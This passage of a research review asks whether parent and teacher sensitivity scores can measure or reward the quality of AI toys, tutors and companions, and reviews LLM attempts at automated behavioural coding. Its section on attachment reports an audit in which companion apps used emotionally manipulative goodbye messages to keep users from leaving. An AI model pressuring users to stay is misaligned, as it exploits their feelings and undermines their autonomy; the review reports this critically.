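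Trials have also measured learning. Nivison and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Jeong and colleagues of programmes encouraging responsive care in rich and poor countries. Children gained 0.38 of a standard deviation in cognition, 0.31 in language and 0.19 in social and emotional outcomes. The effect on social and emotional outcomes was also the smallest in the correlational studies. Follow-up of one well-known video programme found practically no lasting effect on behaviour problems (0.04, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.42), but the interval is so wide that a worthwhile benefit can't be ruled out. Studies of another programme, Attachment and Biobehavioral Catch-up, have reported gains in language and self-regulation, and some of its benefits lasted three to eight years.

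These trials show that programmes aimed at sensitive care can help children, but not that the rise in coded sensitivity caused the benefit. If a correlation of 0.25 described the whole causal effect, a rise of 0.33 in sensitivity would improve security by 0.25 × 0.33, or about 0.08. The actual gain of 0.20 was more than twice that. Coding errors may make the correlation too low. The programmes may also have helped in ways the score doesn't record, for instance by giving an exhausted parent company and encouragement. Or the comparison may be misleading, because the averages for sensitivity and security may not come from the same trials.

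The choice between these explanations matters for the proposal. If coding error is the reason, sensitivity has a larger effect than the correlations suggest, and a system that actually became more sensitive might do a lot of good. If the programmes worked partly in other ways, a developer who copied only the scored behaviour would get only some of the benefit. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to test whether the children who gained most were those whose parents' sensitivity rose most. Even then the result would not be conclusive, because the size of the rise was not randomly assigned. Nivison and colleagues call for more research on whether sensitivity is what makes such programmes effective, and say it is impossible to tell how closely the programmes in Jeong and colleagues' review targeted sensitivity itself.

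### Genes, circumstances and the child's own influence

The correlational studies are far more numerous than the trials, so it matters how much of what they found would survive a stricter test.

Parents give children genes as well as care. A parent who is good with language may find it easier to follow what a toddler is trying to say, and the toddler may inherit that ability. Sensitivity would then predict language without causing it. In response, Nivison and colleagues cite Roisman and Fraley, who used genetic models to divide the correlation between sensitivity and academic skills into genetic and environmental parts, and attributed most of it to the environment. Twin studies also suggest that the home environment children share strongly influences early language and cognition. Genes matter more for emotional and behavioural development, which may be another reason sensitivity predicts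 it so poorly.

This reply addresses genes but not family circumstances, because the environment that twins share includes the family's income, neighbourhood and books. Nivison and colleagues report that sensitivity correlated with language at 0.39 in samples of poorer families and at 0.20 in middle-income and richer ones. This is some evidence that sensitivity is more than a stand-in for income, since a stand-in should predict little among families with similar incomes. But families within such broad groups still differ in many ways, so circumstances could still explain part of the link.

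Comparing siblings removes much more of the difference between families. Nivison and colleagues describe a study in which the sibling who received more sensitive care later made faster progress in understanding words. Income can't explain that result because the siblings shared a home, but genetic differences might, since siblings share only about half of the genes that vary between people.

Children also affect how their parents behave. A baby who gives clear signals and calms down quickly makes it easier for a parent to be sensitive, and the same qualities may help the baby learn. Few studies could separate the two directions of influence, though the sibling study could.

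A further complication is that about 14 per cent of the variation in sensitivity is common to the whole family when researchers observe several members with one another. A child with a sensitive mother is therefore more likely to have other sensitive family members, and researchers who film only the mother will attribute some of their influence to her.

None of these problems invalidates the evidence, and the trials suggest that the association is not entirely spurious. But teachers don't share genes or a home with their pupils, and their scores predict much less. The same will be true of a toy, which is one reason to expect its results to be closer to those for teachers than to those for parents.

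### Culture

Ainsworth developed her idea of sensitivity from observing families in Uganda and Baltimore, but most of the instruments that followed have a narrower origin. Of the eight that Mesman and Emmen identified as the most widely used, five came from the United States and one each from Canada, Britain and Israel (Dawson, 2018, *From Uganda to Baltimore to Alexandra Township*). The research is also concentrated, with 60 per cent of the studies behind the umbrella review conducted in North America.

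Dawson encountered the problem while scoring films for a home-visiting project in a Johannesburg township. One film showed a 22-year-old mother with her five-month-old son. She didn't speak to him, but she tapped a ball closer when he couldn't reach it, gave back a rattle that had rolled off, and fed him when he whined a second time. He seemed content throughout. On a short version of the Maternal Behavior Q-Sort, the card-sorting measure, the mother got only a moderate score. She lost points for not being animated, for not helping the baby learn, and for soothing him with objects and feeding.

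By Ainsworth's definition the mother did well, because she noticed her son's signals and answered them promptly and appropriately. She lost points on the instrument because she lacked a particular style. She also told the researcher she had felt shy in front of the camera, so her silence may have had as much to do with the filming as with custom. We can't separate the two from a single case, but Dawson says the coding team often had this experience, and that South African mothers tended to lose points on the same items.

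Retiz and colleagues raise a similar concern about Latin America. Scales that reward open affection and talk may miss parents who show responsiveness by staying close and through daily routines, as in some rural communities. Of the 14 observational instruments they reviewed, 11 had been used in Latin America, but 13 were originally in English, and the reviewers could find no formal training in Spanish for most of the 14. A company scoring Spanish-speaking children's conversations with a toy would face the same shortage of trained coders, and perhaps the same bias.

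Psychologists disagree about whether sensitivity is universal. Those who think it is argue that all babies need someone to notice and meet their needs, even if how people do this varies from place to place. Mesman and colleagues compared films of families in the Philippines, the Republic of Congo and Mali, and concluded that Ainsworth's scale worked well in all three because it doesn't specify what a fitting response looks like. In another of their studies, mothers in 26 countries largely agreed with the Q-Sort's description of an ideal mother.

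Critics reply that the behaviours in the manuals are not universal, even if the need is. In some Kenyan communities, for example, parents rarely answer a baby's sounds unless the baby is distressed, which a Western coder might score as insensitive. Where grandparents and older siblings share the care, a score for the mother alone may also be a poor measure of what the child receives. Mesman and colleagues have suggested measuring "received sensitivity", the total sensitivity a child receives from everyone.

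Both sides could be right, since they are partly arguing about different things. The Johannesburg mother would probably do well on Ainsworth's broad scale and did only moderately well on a list of specific behaviours. Manual writers choose specific behaviours partly to leave less to the coder's judgement. Dawson argues that a list can reduce one bias while introducing another, because somebody has to decide which behaviours go on it. A developer would face the same trade-off, and might be tempted by the list because it is easier to turn into software.

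Agreement about what good care looks like is also only content evidence. It doesn't show that a given score predicts the same outcomes in Lima as in Toronto. Li and colleagues found stronger links in Chinese classrooms, which suggests that the strength of these links varies between countries. A developer therefore can't assume that one set of validity figures will hold in every country where the product is sold.

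### What effects of this size would justify

Suppose the new version of a toy scores half a standard deviation higher for sensitivity than the old one. If the correlation of 0.26 between sensitivity and language were entirely causal, and if it held for a toy, which nobody has shown, the new version would improve children's language by 0.5 × 0.26, or 0.13 of a standard deviation. An average child would move from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. If the effect were as weak as the significant CLASS correlations, 0.06 to 0.09, the gain would be less than 0.05 of a standard deviation.

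A gain of 0.13 is small for one child but could be worth having across a million, particularly if the better version costs no more to run. If the company has to choose between two equally safe and equally expensive versions, it could reasonably prefer the one that scores higher, because the evidence from parents and the trials makes it more likely than not that sensitive responses help children learn.

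The same figures would not justify telling parents that the toy improves their child's language. To support that claim, the company would need to randomly assign children to the two versions and test their language later. It would need about 930 children per version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. This is expensive, but a company with a million users could easily afford it. With a correlation of 0.25, scores could also rise a lot without any benefit to children, and this becomes more of a problem the harder a developer optimises for the score.

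A child's score is not enough to decide whether that child is doing well, because most of the children flagged in Sharp and colleagues' study were false alarms.

None of these reviews compares coded scores with engagement, so they can't show which is the better proxy. They do suggest that coded scores are most likely to be useful for something like a tutor or a storytelling toy, because the scores predict language and cognition best. They are weakest at predicting emotional and behavioural problems, and the most serious complaints about engagement concern people's emotional lives. A high sensitivity score would therefore be poor evidence that a companion chatbot's users are safe from emotional harm.

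## Applying caregiver measures to an AI system

The evidence that sensitivity predicts children's language comes from studies of children with human adults. A developer who relies on it for a talking toy has to assume both that a sensitivity score of 5 reflects the same quality in a machine's replies as in a parent's, and that this quality benefits a child as much when it comes from a machine.

The measurement claim requires what psychologists call measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), a position paper, treats it as a necessary condition for comparing scores between populations, such as people and language models. Suppose a score works like this:

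score = a + b × quality + error

Suppose a coded score equals a plus b times the quality of the interaction. Strong invariance requires a and b to be the same for humans and machines, while a weaker form requires only the same b. If coders give every machine an extra point because it never sounds tired, a is higher for machines. A developer could then still use the scores to compare two toys, but not to compare a toy with a parent. If b is close to zero for machines, the higher-scoring toy may be no better than the other.

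Psychological tests made for people can give misleading results for language models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores didn't match how the models behaved in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with that behaviour. Coded measures of interaction have an advantage over such tests because coders watch what a system does instead of asking it about itself. But coders still infer a general quality from a short sample of behaviour, and that inference may not work for a machine.

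The premise that caregiver measures apply to an AI system could hold for some products and fail for others. A reading tutor for a five-year-old is closest to what developmental psychologists have studied, a more capable partner helping a young child with a task. A companion app for a teenager offers emotional support, with no task to finish. A general assistant for an adult serves someone who may understand her own needs much better than the assistant does.

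### Experiments with a responsive character

The argument for applying caregiver measures to an AI system is that sensitivity describes behaviour. The girl with the farmyard puzzle got a useful hint when her uncle asked what she could see on the piece, and a toy that asked the same question at the same moment would have given her the same hint.

The best evidence comes from two trials with *Elinor Wonders Why*, an American science cartoon for young children. In *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement* (Xu, Vigil and colleagues, 2022), 77 children aged four to six watched an 11-minute episode about thick and runny liquids. For half the children, Elinor, the main character, stopped to ask nine questions and responded to what the child said. These children scored 0.33 standard deviations higher on a science test afterwards, adjusting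 for age and language (p = 0.05). But their version lasted four minutes longer, and the trial couldn't separate the effect of Elinor's responses from the effect of being asked questions.

In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues randomly assigned children aged about four to seven to one of three versions of two episodes, and 246 children finished. The first version was the ordinary broadcast. In the second, the character Elinor asked questions, paused, and gave the same generic reply whatever the child said. In the third, the responsive version, software transcribed the child's answer and sorted it into one of several prepared categories. Elinor then confirmed and expanded on a correct answer, or followed a wrong one with a clue or a choice of answers. The software's sorting agreed closely with a trained researcher's (a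 kappa of 0.88).

| Version | Average test score (out of 45) | Advantage of the responsive version, adjusted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | 28.4 | |
| Same questions, generic replies | 26.9 | 0.16 SD (p = 0.046) |
| No interaction | 25.1 | 0.32 SD (p < 0.001) |

About half of the benefit therefore came from the questions and half from the responses. The benefit from the responses is the part that resembles sensitivity, and the evidence for it is weaker. The adjusted figures exclude four children with very low scores, and including them raises the p-value for responsive versus generic replies to 0.06. The children took the test right after each episode, so the trial can't show whether the advantage lasted.

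Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is even closer to the reading tutor. Children aged three to six heard a story while a machine or a person asked them questions and responded to their answers. Their comprehension improved with either partner.

These results support the effects claim for a structured lesson with a young child. They don't test the measurement claim, because nobody scored Elinor with a caregiver coding manual. Elinor also chose from replies that people had written and checked beforehand, whereas a tutor built on a large language model writes its own.

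Caregiver scales seem able to describe a machine's failures. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study in which researchers filmed 14 young children playing with Gabbo, a talking soft toy. When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", the toy misheard and called itself "a happy little bot". When another three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open it and changed the subject. In Ainsworth's terms, the toy failed to notice the first signal and responded inappropriately to the second. An observer can mark these replies down without a theory of machine minds, so low scores may transfer to AI systems more safely than high ones.

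### A relationship or a style of reply

A high score for a parent is informative partly because a mother who reads her son's signals well during ten minutes of play is likely to do so at bedtime and when he is ill, and she will still be his mother next year. The score's correlations with attachment and language depend on the filmed play being representative of thousands of hours of care. An AI reading tutor's score covers only how it replies during reading. The tutor may ask an excellent question about a picture but have no way to detect that the child hasn't slept.

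The tutor's score could still be a fair sample of the tutoring. But part of the correlation found for parents comes from the rest of the care they give, and that part can't apply to a tutor, as the weaker results for teachers suggest.

Some developmental scientists think machine responsiveness differs in kind from human responsiveness, at least for babies. Roche, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (2025), in *Policy guardrails needed as babies around the world begin to interact*, describe exchanges with AI as responsive but "emotionally hollow". They argue that babies learn from the slightly irregular timing of human interaction and from its friction, which co-author Dana Suskind considers important. They present no data on babies using AI and say repeatedly that nobody knows how it will affect them. Their argument is also weaker for a five-year-old who has already learned to talk with people and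 uses an AI tutor for fifteen minutes a day.

Older children do seem to notice the difference between a chatbot and a person. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) had 23 children aged five and six tell stories with a chatbot, with a parent, and with both together. The children attributed fewer mental abilities to the chatbot than to the parent, though they still credited it with a good deal of perception and knowledge. How human they thought it was was not associated with how many turns they took with it. A child can apparently keep up a conversation with a chatbot without thinking of it as a person, which is mildly encouraging for the tutor. But the sample was small, and a researcher checked everything the chatbot wrote before the children heard it.

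A caregiver and the teenager's companion can earn the same score for the same words, even when the words mean different things. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 pairs of parents and adolescents aged 11 to 15 two short chatbot conversations about a student whose group had ignored their ideas. Both chatbots encouraged the student to speak to the group. The "relational" chatbot also said that it cared and would always be there to listen, while the "transparent" one mentioned that AI doesn't have feelings and referred to what many students experience. A coder would probably count an aunt's promise always to be there as support, and the aunt might keep it, but the company behind a chatbot that makes the same promise can withdraw the app at any time.

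The adolescents preferred the relational style more often than parents did. On five-point scales, they rated the relational chatbot higher than the transparent one for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and trust (3.95 against 3.64). Kim and colleagues report that adolescents found the two about equally helpful, though their average helpfulness ratings (4.29 and 3.88) differed more than their trust ratings. Adolescents who preferred the relational style had poorer relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than those who preferred the transparent style or liked both. The participants only read the conversations, so the study doesn't show the effects of using either chatbot for months. It suggests, however, that a scale that rewards warmth would favour the style that appeals most to the adolescents who are most likely to become dependent on it.

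### Attachment to a product

If a sensitivity score means the same thing for a machine as for a parent, a machine that scores high should encourage attachment, which parents may not want a child to feel towards a product. In human pairs, the score predicts both attachment and language, so a developer who raises it to improve a child's language can't assume that attachment will stay the same.

De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that many adults are already attached to companion apps in the technical sense. Psychologists recognize attachment by four signs: people try to stay close to the other, suffer when separated, turn to the other for comfort, and draw enough security from the relationship to go out and do other things. De Freitas finds some evidence of all four, partly from his own earlier studies. Users of Replika, a companion app,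 said they felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked their assistant below every human relationship. Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology in the comparison, but less than losing a pet. The evidence is weakest that the relationship gives people the security to do other things.

De Freitas doesn't think attachment is bad in itself, since a companion can relieve loneliness and give comfort. His main worry is what he calls caregiving capture, in which an app appears to need care, so that leaving feels like abandoning somebody. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, which found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to say goodbye, with messages such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A caregiver scale could detect this, because a companion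 that pressures the user to stay is putting its apparent wishes ahead of the user's. But the coders would have to see the end of the conversation, which a five-minute sample from the middle would leave out.

Other harms would not appear in any single conversation. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, analyse four traits in detail: relationships with no natural end, the risk that the company will shut the product down, an anxious need for reassurance, and a tendency to make users feel protective. They link each trait to possible causes, such as training for engagement, and possible harms, such as reduced autonomy, and present these links as hypotheses for others to test. The first two traits are particularly hard to capture with a coded score, because a companion could score perfectly in every session until the company shuts it down.

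Childhood has something like a natural end, since a child gradually needs a parent less. Knox and colleagues point out that a product can also be designed with a natural end. Some Tamagotchis, the pocket-sized digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left, which gave the child a happy ending. A companion app could do something similar, but that would lower its retention figures.

A tutor may avoid most of this. In the smaller Elinor trial, children who talked with her rated her as more responsive than children who did not, but were no more attached to her (2.82 against 2.81 out of 4). The fifteen-minute session was too short for an attachment to form, so the result shows only that children can benefit from responsiveness before they become attached.

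### Adults' own aims

A baby's signals are a fairly good guide to what he needs, and when they aren't, the parent decides. An adult, though, has views about her own wants. Knox and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a cigarette now but also wants to stop smoking. Giving her the cigarette satisfies the immediate desire but works against the one she endorses on reflection. A coder who sees only a request and a quick, fitting response would score the exchange highly.

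Suppose two people ask an assistant to write a letter of complaint in French. One needs a refund, and the other is studying for an exam and has decided to write her own letters. A complete letter is good help for the first person but poor help for the second, even though the two transcripts may be identical. To score the assistant, a coder would need to know each user's goal. A manual for coding caregivers' interactions with babies has no reason to require that information.

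*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem by scoring assistants on six behaviours that may support a person's agency, meaning their capacity to shape their own future: asking clarifying questions, leaving the user's values alone, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and keeping social boundaries. In the learning test, a simulated user asks to be guided without being told the answer. The assistant starts with 10 points and loses 7 for giving the answer, 5 for giving a method that requires no thought from the user, and 4 for asking no guiding questions, among other deductions.

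In that test, the researchers wrote the user's aim into the question, but in ordinary use the assistant would often have to ask or guess. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that experienced users may prefer a quick answer with assumptions to a clarifying question, and they discourage developers from treating the results as a score to maximize. Their test also conflicts with caregiver scales in places. For example, an assistant loses marks for agreeing to be the user's boyfriend or financial adviser, however affectionate or attentive it would be in the role.

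### Four things to code

Developmental coding manuals differ in whom they score, and the choice matters more when one partner is an AI product. Coders could score the AI's turns, the user's behaviour, the exchange as a whole, or the user's interactions with other people, and training the AI on each of these scores would encourage different behaviour.

| What coders score | What it rewards | How it could go wrong |
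| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI's turns | Timely, fitting replies | The replies sound right but don't help |
| The user's behaviour | Talking, reasoning, persisting | The AI keeps the user talking |
| The exchange as a whole | Partners who take up each other's ideas | The AI avoids all disagreement |
| Interactions with other people | More or better time with family and friends | The AI gets credit or blame for other people's behaviour |

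The AI's own turns are the easiest to score and to change, since the developer controls them. But scoring them alone measures only the help offered. Coders who read only an AI tutor's turns will give a good question the same score whether or not the child is still listening.

Scoring the user's behaviour comes closer to measuring the benefit, but how well that behaviour indicates benefit depends on the partner. In the larger Elinor trial, children who answered more questions learned more when Elinor responded to their answers (a correlation of 0.53). With generic replies, the correlation was only 0.19 and not statistically significant. The difference remained after Xu and colleagues adjusted for age, language and earlier science knowledge. Visual attention would have been an even worse target than response rate, because children in the smaller trial who talked with Elinor learned more but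 looked at the screen less (74 per cent of the time against 87).

Scoring the exchange as a whole can show whether the partners build on each other's contributions. *Tinker Tales* (2026), a study of a system that makes up stories with children, coded the kinds of questions the AI asked, what the child contributed to the story and whether the AI took up the child's ideas. The study developed these codes from its own transcripts, so the scores have no established link with later outcomes. Scoring a companion or an assistant on how smooth its exchanges are could also reward it for agreeing when the user needs to hear an objection.

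The user's interactions with other people are the hardest to observe, but they may matter most for an AI companion. *PAPEL* (2026), a system that helps parents teach preschoolers English through play, was evaluated partly by counting the turns between parent and child separately from their turns with the system. *PACEE* (2025), which helps parents talk with young children about emotions, produced significantly longer sessions than a comparison system. Longer talk between a parent and child is a more promising sign than longer talk with a chatbot, but it is still a measure of duration, and the sessions might have been longer only because families needed more time to use the system.

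In *Beyond the Engagement Trap* (2026), the Joan Ganz Cooney Center, a research centre on children's media, proposes that designers move from "interactive" systems, which hold a child's attention, to "relational" ones, which turn the child towards friends, family and teachers. It also proposes "developmental" systems, which help less as the child becomes more competent, in place of systems that adapt to maximize time spent. Some parents want similar behaviour from chatbots. The codes in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) include referring the child to a parent, asking the child to think, and reminding the child that the chatbot isn't human.

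Scoring single replies doesn't suit either of the Center's goals. Coders could easily count how often a tutor says "Ask your dad," but a tutor that said it after every question would be useless, and the count wouldn't show whether the child asked him or what happened next. To recognize help that fades, coders would need to compare sessions. If a tutor gives a child six hints per page in September and two in March, that is good tutoring if the pages are equally hard and she reads them as well as before, but neglect if she is now guessing. Hint counts alone couldn't distinguish the two.

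The Center mentions early evidence that products built on developmental principles are more engaging over time, but it doesn't cite any. If the claim is wrong, a company would have to accept less use as a sign of success. In the robot withdrawal study, many families did more together once the robot was gone, so scores based only on interactions with a product may miss the activities it displaces.

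### Care as support for agency

A wider theory of care supports the idea of fading help. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik argues in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023) that care differs from an exchange between equals because the carer has resources the other person lacks, and uses them to help that person pursue goals the carer may not share. Carers therefore have to balance taking responsibility for people with respecting their independence. Teachers and therapists have to do this too, because part of their job is to help people form their own desires.

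In *The cognitive science of caregiving* (Gopnik, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues), Gopnik separates three aims a carer might have: promoting what is objectively good for the other person, promoting what that person considers good, and providing the resources for the person to pursue goals independently, whatever they turn out to be. Existing sensitivity scales mostly reward the first two.

Kleiman-Weiner (2024) expresses the third aim mathematically in *Computational Principles of Caregiving*. He says a carer should choose the action that leaves the other person best off later, when that person must act alone. If U₁ is how well a child does now, U₂ is how well she does later without help, and E is the expected value, then an ordinary helper chooses the action with the highest E(U₁), while a good carer chooses the one with the highest E(U₂).

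Suppose a child is stuck on a word. If the tutor reads it to her, she will finish the sentence but has a 30 per cent chance of reading the word alone tomorrow. If the tutor gives a hint, she has a 70 per cent chance of reading the word now and a 50 per cent chance of reading it alone tomorrow. The helper reads her the word, while the carer gives the hint because it improves her chances tomorrow. Real tutors don't know these probabilities, and Kleiman-Weiner accepts that nobody can optimize the later result directly.

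In the same symposium, Shachnai and Leonard report data from more than 400 American parents and their preschool children. The parents often misjudged what their child could do and how much the child would gain from trying, so they took over unnecessarily. A tutor that matched the average parent would therefore take over too often.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, extends to adults both Gopnik's idea and the writer Brian Christian's related argument that a carer sometimes has to resist what a person immediately wants. Rousse calls for AI to move "from catering to caring". He suggests asking whether a system leaves people open to what matters to them, whether it helps them put their concerns into words or does it for them, whether it clarifies a difficult choice or makes it for them, and whether it strengthens or bypasses the ways people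 make and keep commitments to one another. A coder could judge from a transcript whether an assistant drafted a user's apology or helped her work out what to say, but would find it much harder to judge whether she had become less open to what matters to her.

Most people who use an accountant do not want to learn tax law, and delegating dull work can leave them more time for decisions they care about. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies this idea to programming by training an assistant to complete the predictable parts of the text and stop where the next step is less predictable, so that the person makes the important design choices. A scale for agency should therefore reward independence where a person wants it, without treating all delegation as failure.

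Psychologists already measure some aspects of interaction quality. The sensitivity composite in *Interpersonal Engagement Mediates the Relation between Maternal Affect and Externalising Behaviour* adds together scores for emotional support, respect for the child's autonomy, and lack of hostility. In *Parent Provision of Choice Is a Key Component of Autonomy Support*, Castelo, Meuwissen and colleagues (2022) scored three components of autonomy support separately as 366 parents helped preschoolers with difficult puzzles, and tested the children's executive function. With age held constant, executive function correlated with offering choices at 0.34, adapting help to the child at 0.27, and giving encouraging hints in a positive tone at 0.14. Only offering choices still predicted executive function when the analysis included all three.

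The study is correlational, so children may get more choices because they have better self-control. But a pleasant, encouraging tone was the weakest predictor, and it is probably what a language model can produce most easily. A developer who scored only overall support could see the score rise without any change in how much the child decides.

A scale for agency would have to include at least the following:

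- whether the system offers real choices and follows the person's lead
- whether it gives as much help as the person needs, with low marks for abandoning someone who is stuck as well as for taking over
- whether it finds out what the person is trying to achieve, including aims that conflict with the immediate request
- whether it lets the person disagree, stop or leave without pressure
- what the person can do later without it, and whether other people remain part of the person's life

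Coders could score most of the first four from complete conversations, but the last needs evidence from outside them. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (2026) is narrower in scope and scores replies for support, respect for autonomy, and the risks of dependency and coercion. Choosing replies by a combination of these scores did better on the project's own measure than two standard training methods. The score for dependency risk is a prediction from the wording, so researchers would need to follow users over time to find out whether they became less dependent.

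### A study that would settle the premise

For the reading tutor, researchers could randomly assign children to four groups, two reading with human tutors and two with an AI, for the same number of sessions over several months. In each pair, one group's tutor would respond closely to what the child said, while the other's would ask the same questions but give friendly, generic replies. The larger Elinor trial included both AI conditions, but for only two episodes.

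Coders would score the sessions with an established manual. To test the measurement claim, researchers could have one actor re-record all the tutors' lines, so that coders couldn't tell people from machines. If other coders who were told which tutors were machines gave different scores, the scores would partly reflect coders' beliefs about the tutor. To test the effects claim, researchers would check how well each child read an unfamiliar book alone some months later. If the premise is right, the responsive style should raise both the scores and the children's reading about as much with an AI as with a person.

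Such a study would need roughly 7,400 children, about 1,860 in each of four groups. This assumes that the responsive style improves reading by 0.13 of a standard deviation with human tutors and not at all with an AI, and that the study should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. A reading test beforehand that explained half of the variation in the results would halve the number of children needed. Comparing only two versions of an AI tutor would take about a quarter as many children as the full study.

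The companion needs a different study, because it would be wrong to give distressed teenagers deliberately poor replies. Researchers could compare two acceptable styles, such as Kim and colleagues' relational and transparent chatbots, with a group that had no companion. They would need to follow loneliness, friendships and how easily the teenagers could stop using the app, since a style might reduce loneliness but weaken friendships and make the app harder to give up. Adults using the general assistant could state their aims at the start and report months later whether they had made progress and still endorsed those aims. Those who wanted to learn something would also take a test without the assistant.

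## Automated coding of interaction quality

A study of that size would produce far more recordings than people could code, and a developer who wants to use coded scores as a reward would have to automate the coding anyway. The proposal therefore depends on software that can apply a coding manual about as well as trained people do.

Several teams have tested automated coding since 2023. Their results vary with the coding manual, the behaviour being coded and the statistic used to measure agreement. In one case, the choice of statistic makes weak agreement look acceptable.

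### From recording to score

Prescott, Kommineni and colleagues (2026) describe each step of such a system in *Towards Automated Clinical Behavioral Coding with Large Language Models*. They worked with the Brief Observation of Social Communication Change (BOSCC), which tracks whether an autistic child's social communication changes during treatment. An examiner plays and talks with the child for about 12 minutes, and trained coders then score 20 items from 0 to 5, with higher scores for more atypical behaviour. The team tried to automate two items that depend on speech, one on how far the child takes part in back-and-forth talk on a topic and the other on echoed or repetitive speech. They had 163 recordings of 38 children, 7 of them autistic, and coders had scored the two halves of each recording separately.

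The child wears a microphone, and speech-recognition software first transcribes the recording and timestamps each utterance. Transcription errors can affect the final score. When one child said "A cookie!", the software transcribed it as "I'm cookie", and the language model treated this as an odd way of referring to oneself.

Another program then labels each utterance as the child's or the examiner's, a step called diarization. Without these labels, a language model must infer who asked a question and who answered it. Adding the labels improved the results in 12 of 14 comparisons. For one model, accuracy on back-and-forth talk rose from 15.9 to 33.6 per cent.

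BOSCC coders reach each score by following a decision tree. Prescott and colleagues turned every branch into a yes-or-no question, with definitions and exclusions, and had the language model answer each question without seeing its other answers. They asked each question five times and used the majority answers to follow the tree to a score.

The team compared these scores with the coders' using balanced accuracy, which is the share of correct results for each outcome, averaged across outcomes so that common ones don't count for more. The tree for back-and-forth talk has seven end points, so a model that always chose the same one would score 14.3 per cent. The best models scored 33.6 per cent, and one of them reached 37.9 per cent when given four worked examples. For repetitive speech, the best result was 26.3 per cent, against 16.7 per cent by chance.

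These figures are low partly because a result counts as correct only if the model answers every question on the coder's path correctly. If a path has four questions and the model gets each one right 75 per cent of the time, it will get the whole path right only about 32 per cent of the time, assuming its errors are independent.

The model also made errors in applying the manual's definitions. One question asks whether the child answered at least two linked questions on the same topic. Of the 22 segments that reached this question, the model answered no for 21 and missed every segment where the correct answer was yes. In one recording, the examiner asked which door to open, the child said "number one", and the examiner asked where number one was. Under the manual, this is one continuing exchange, but the model didn't code it that way.

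Adding audio to the labelled transcript hardly changed the model's result for back-and-forth talk and made its result for repetitive speech about 8 points worse. Prescott and colleagues conclude that the models pick up some of what human coders score but can't yet do the coding alone. They tested only small open models from the Qwen and Gemma families, so the results are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do. Only one coder scored each segment, so the study couldn't measure how often two coders would have agreed.

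### GPT-5 as a classroom observer

Fong and colleagues tested a stronger model, GPT-5, on all ten dimensions of CLASS. They used it through the AI company Perplexity on 7 and 8 August 2025 to score Hong Kong kindergarten classes. Bilingual researchers had transcribed the recordings, which were mostly in Chinese, so speech recognition couldn't introduce errors.

GPT-5 received the CLASS manual and then completed four rounds of practice. In each round, it received two transcripts with the human raters' scores and notes, scored two more, and then received the human scores for those. After these 16 transcripts, it scored the other 71. The researchers compared its scores with the average scores from trained raters who had watched the videos.

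| CLASS domain | Average human score | Average GPT-5 score | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional support | 5.49 | 4.69 | 0.41 |
| Classroom organization | 5.12 | 5.13 | 0.12 |
| Instructional support | 2.94 | 3.22 | 0.20 |

GPT-5 scored emotional support 0.8 of a point lower than the raters did but ranked the observations somewhat similarly. Its average score for classroom organization almost exactly matched the raters' average, but its scores were a poor guide to which classes the raters thought were better organized. Only the correlation for emotional support was statistically significant.

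Fong and colleagues' headline figure is much more encouraging. They report a weighted kappa of 0.68 between GPT-5 and the human raters, which they call moderate agreement and a reliable standard for CLASS. They don't say that they pooled the ten dimensions to calculate it, but they almost certainly did. A weighted kappa is normally no higher than the correlation between the same scores, and no single dimension had a correlation above 0.44. The published confidence interval, 0.65 to 0.72, is also about as narrow as expected from 710 pairs of scores. With only the 71 pairs from a single dimension, it would be about three times as wide.

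Pooling inflates agreement here, as it did in the example of the two coders who agreed only about which dimension gets higher scores. The published averages, spreads and correlations imply a pooled kappa of about 0.65 with quadratic weights. If GPT-5 had kept the same averages and spreads but ranked the observations at random on every dimension, the pooled kappa would still be about 0.58. Most of the headline figure therefore reflects the fact that, in nearly every class in the sample, teachers were rarely hostile and seldom pushed children's thinking. GPT-5 could have learned this from its 16 practice transcripts.

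The kappa and the correlations are both correct, but a developer comparing two tutors needs the correlations, because they show whether the software scores better sessions higher than worse ones. The correlations are uncertain, because there were only 71 observations. The 95 per cent interval for the instructional support correlation runs from about −0.04 to 0.41, and it should be wider still, since many classrooms contributed more than one observation.

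Unreliable human scores may be part of the problem. The raters' kappas, between 0.67 and 0.86, may also be pooled across dimensions, and the study does not report how well two people agreed on each one. If they agreed poorly on productivity, for example, no software could have matched their scores closely.

GPT-5 also had less information than the raters, who could see the children move and hear the teacher's tone. This may explain the poor result for classroom organization. It can't easily explain why the correlation was only 0.14 for language modelling, which depends on what the teacher says, but 0.44 for positive climate, where faces and voices matter a lot. Fong and colleagues had expected agreement to be best on instructional language. Of the three instructional dimensions, only quality of feedback had a significant correlation with the human scores (0.27).

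The researchers chose videos with clear speech and preferably only one teacher, which excluded 83 per cent of the original footage. Results would probably be worse in an ordinary classroom with several adults talking at once.

### Small judgements added together

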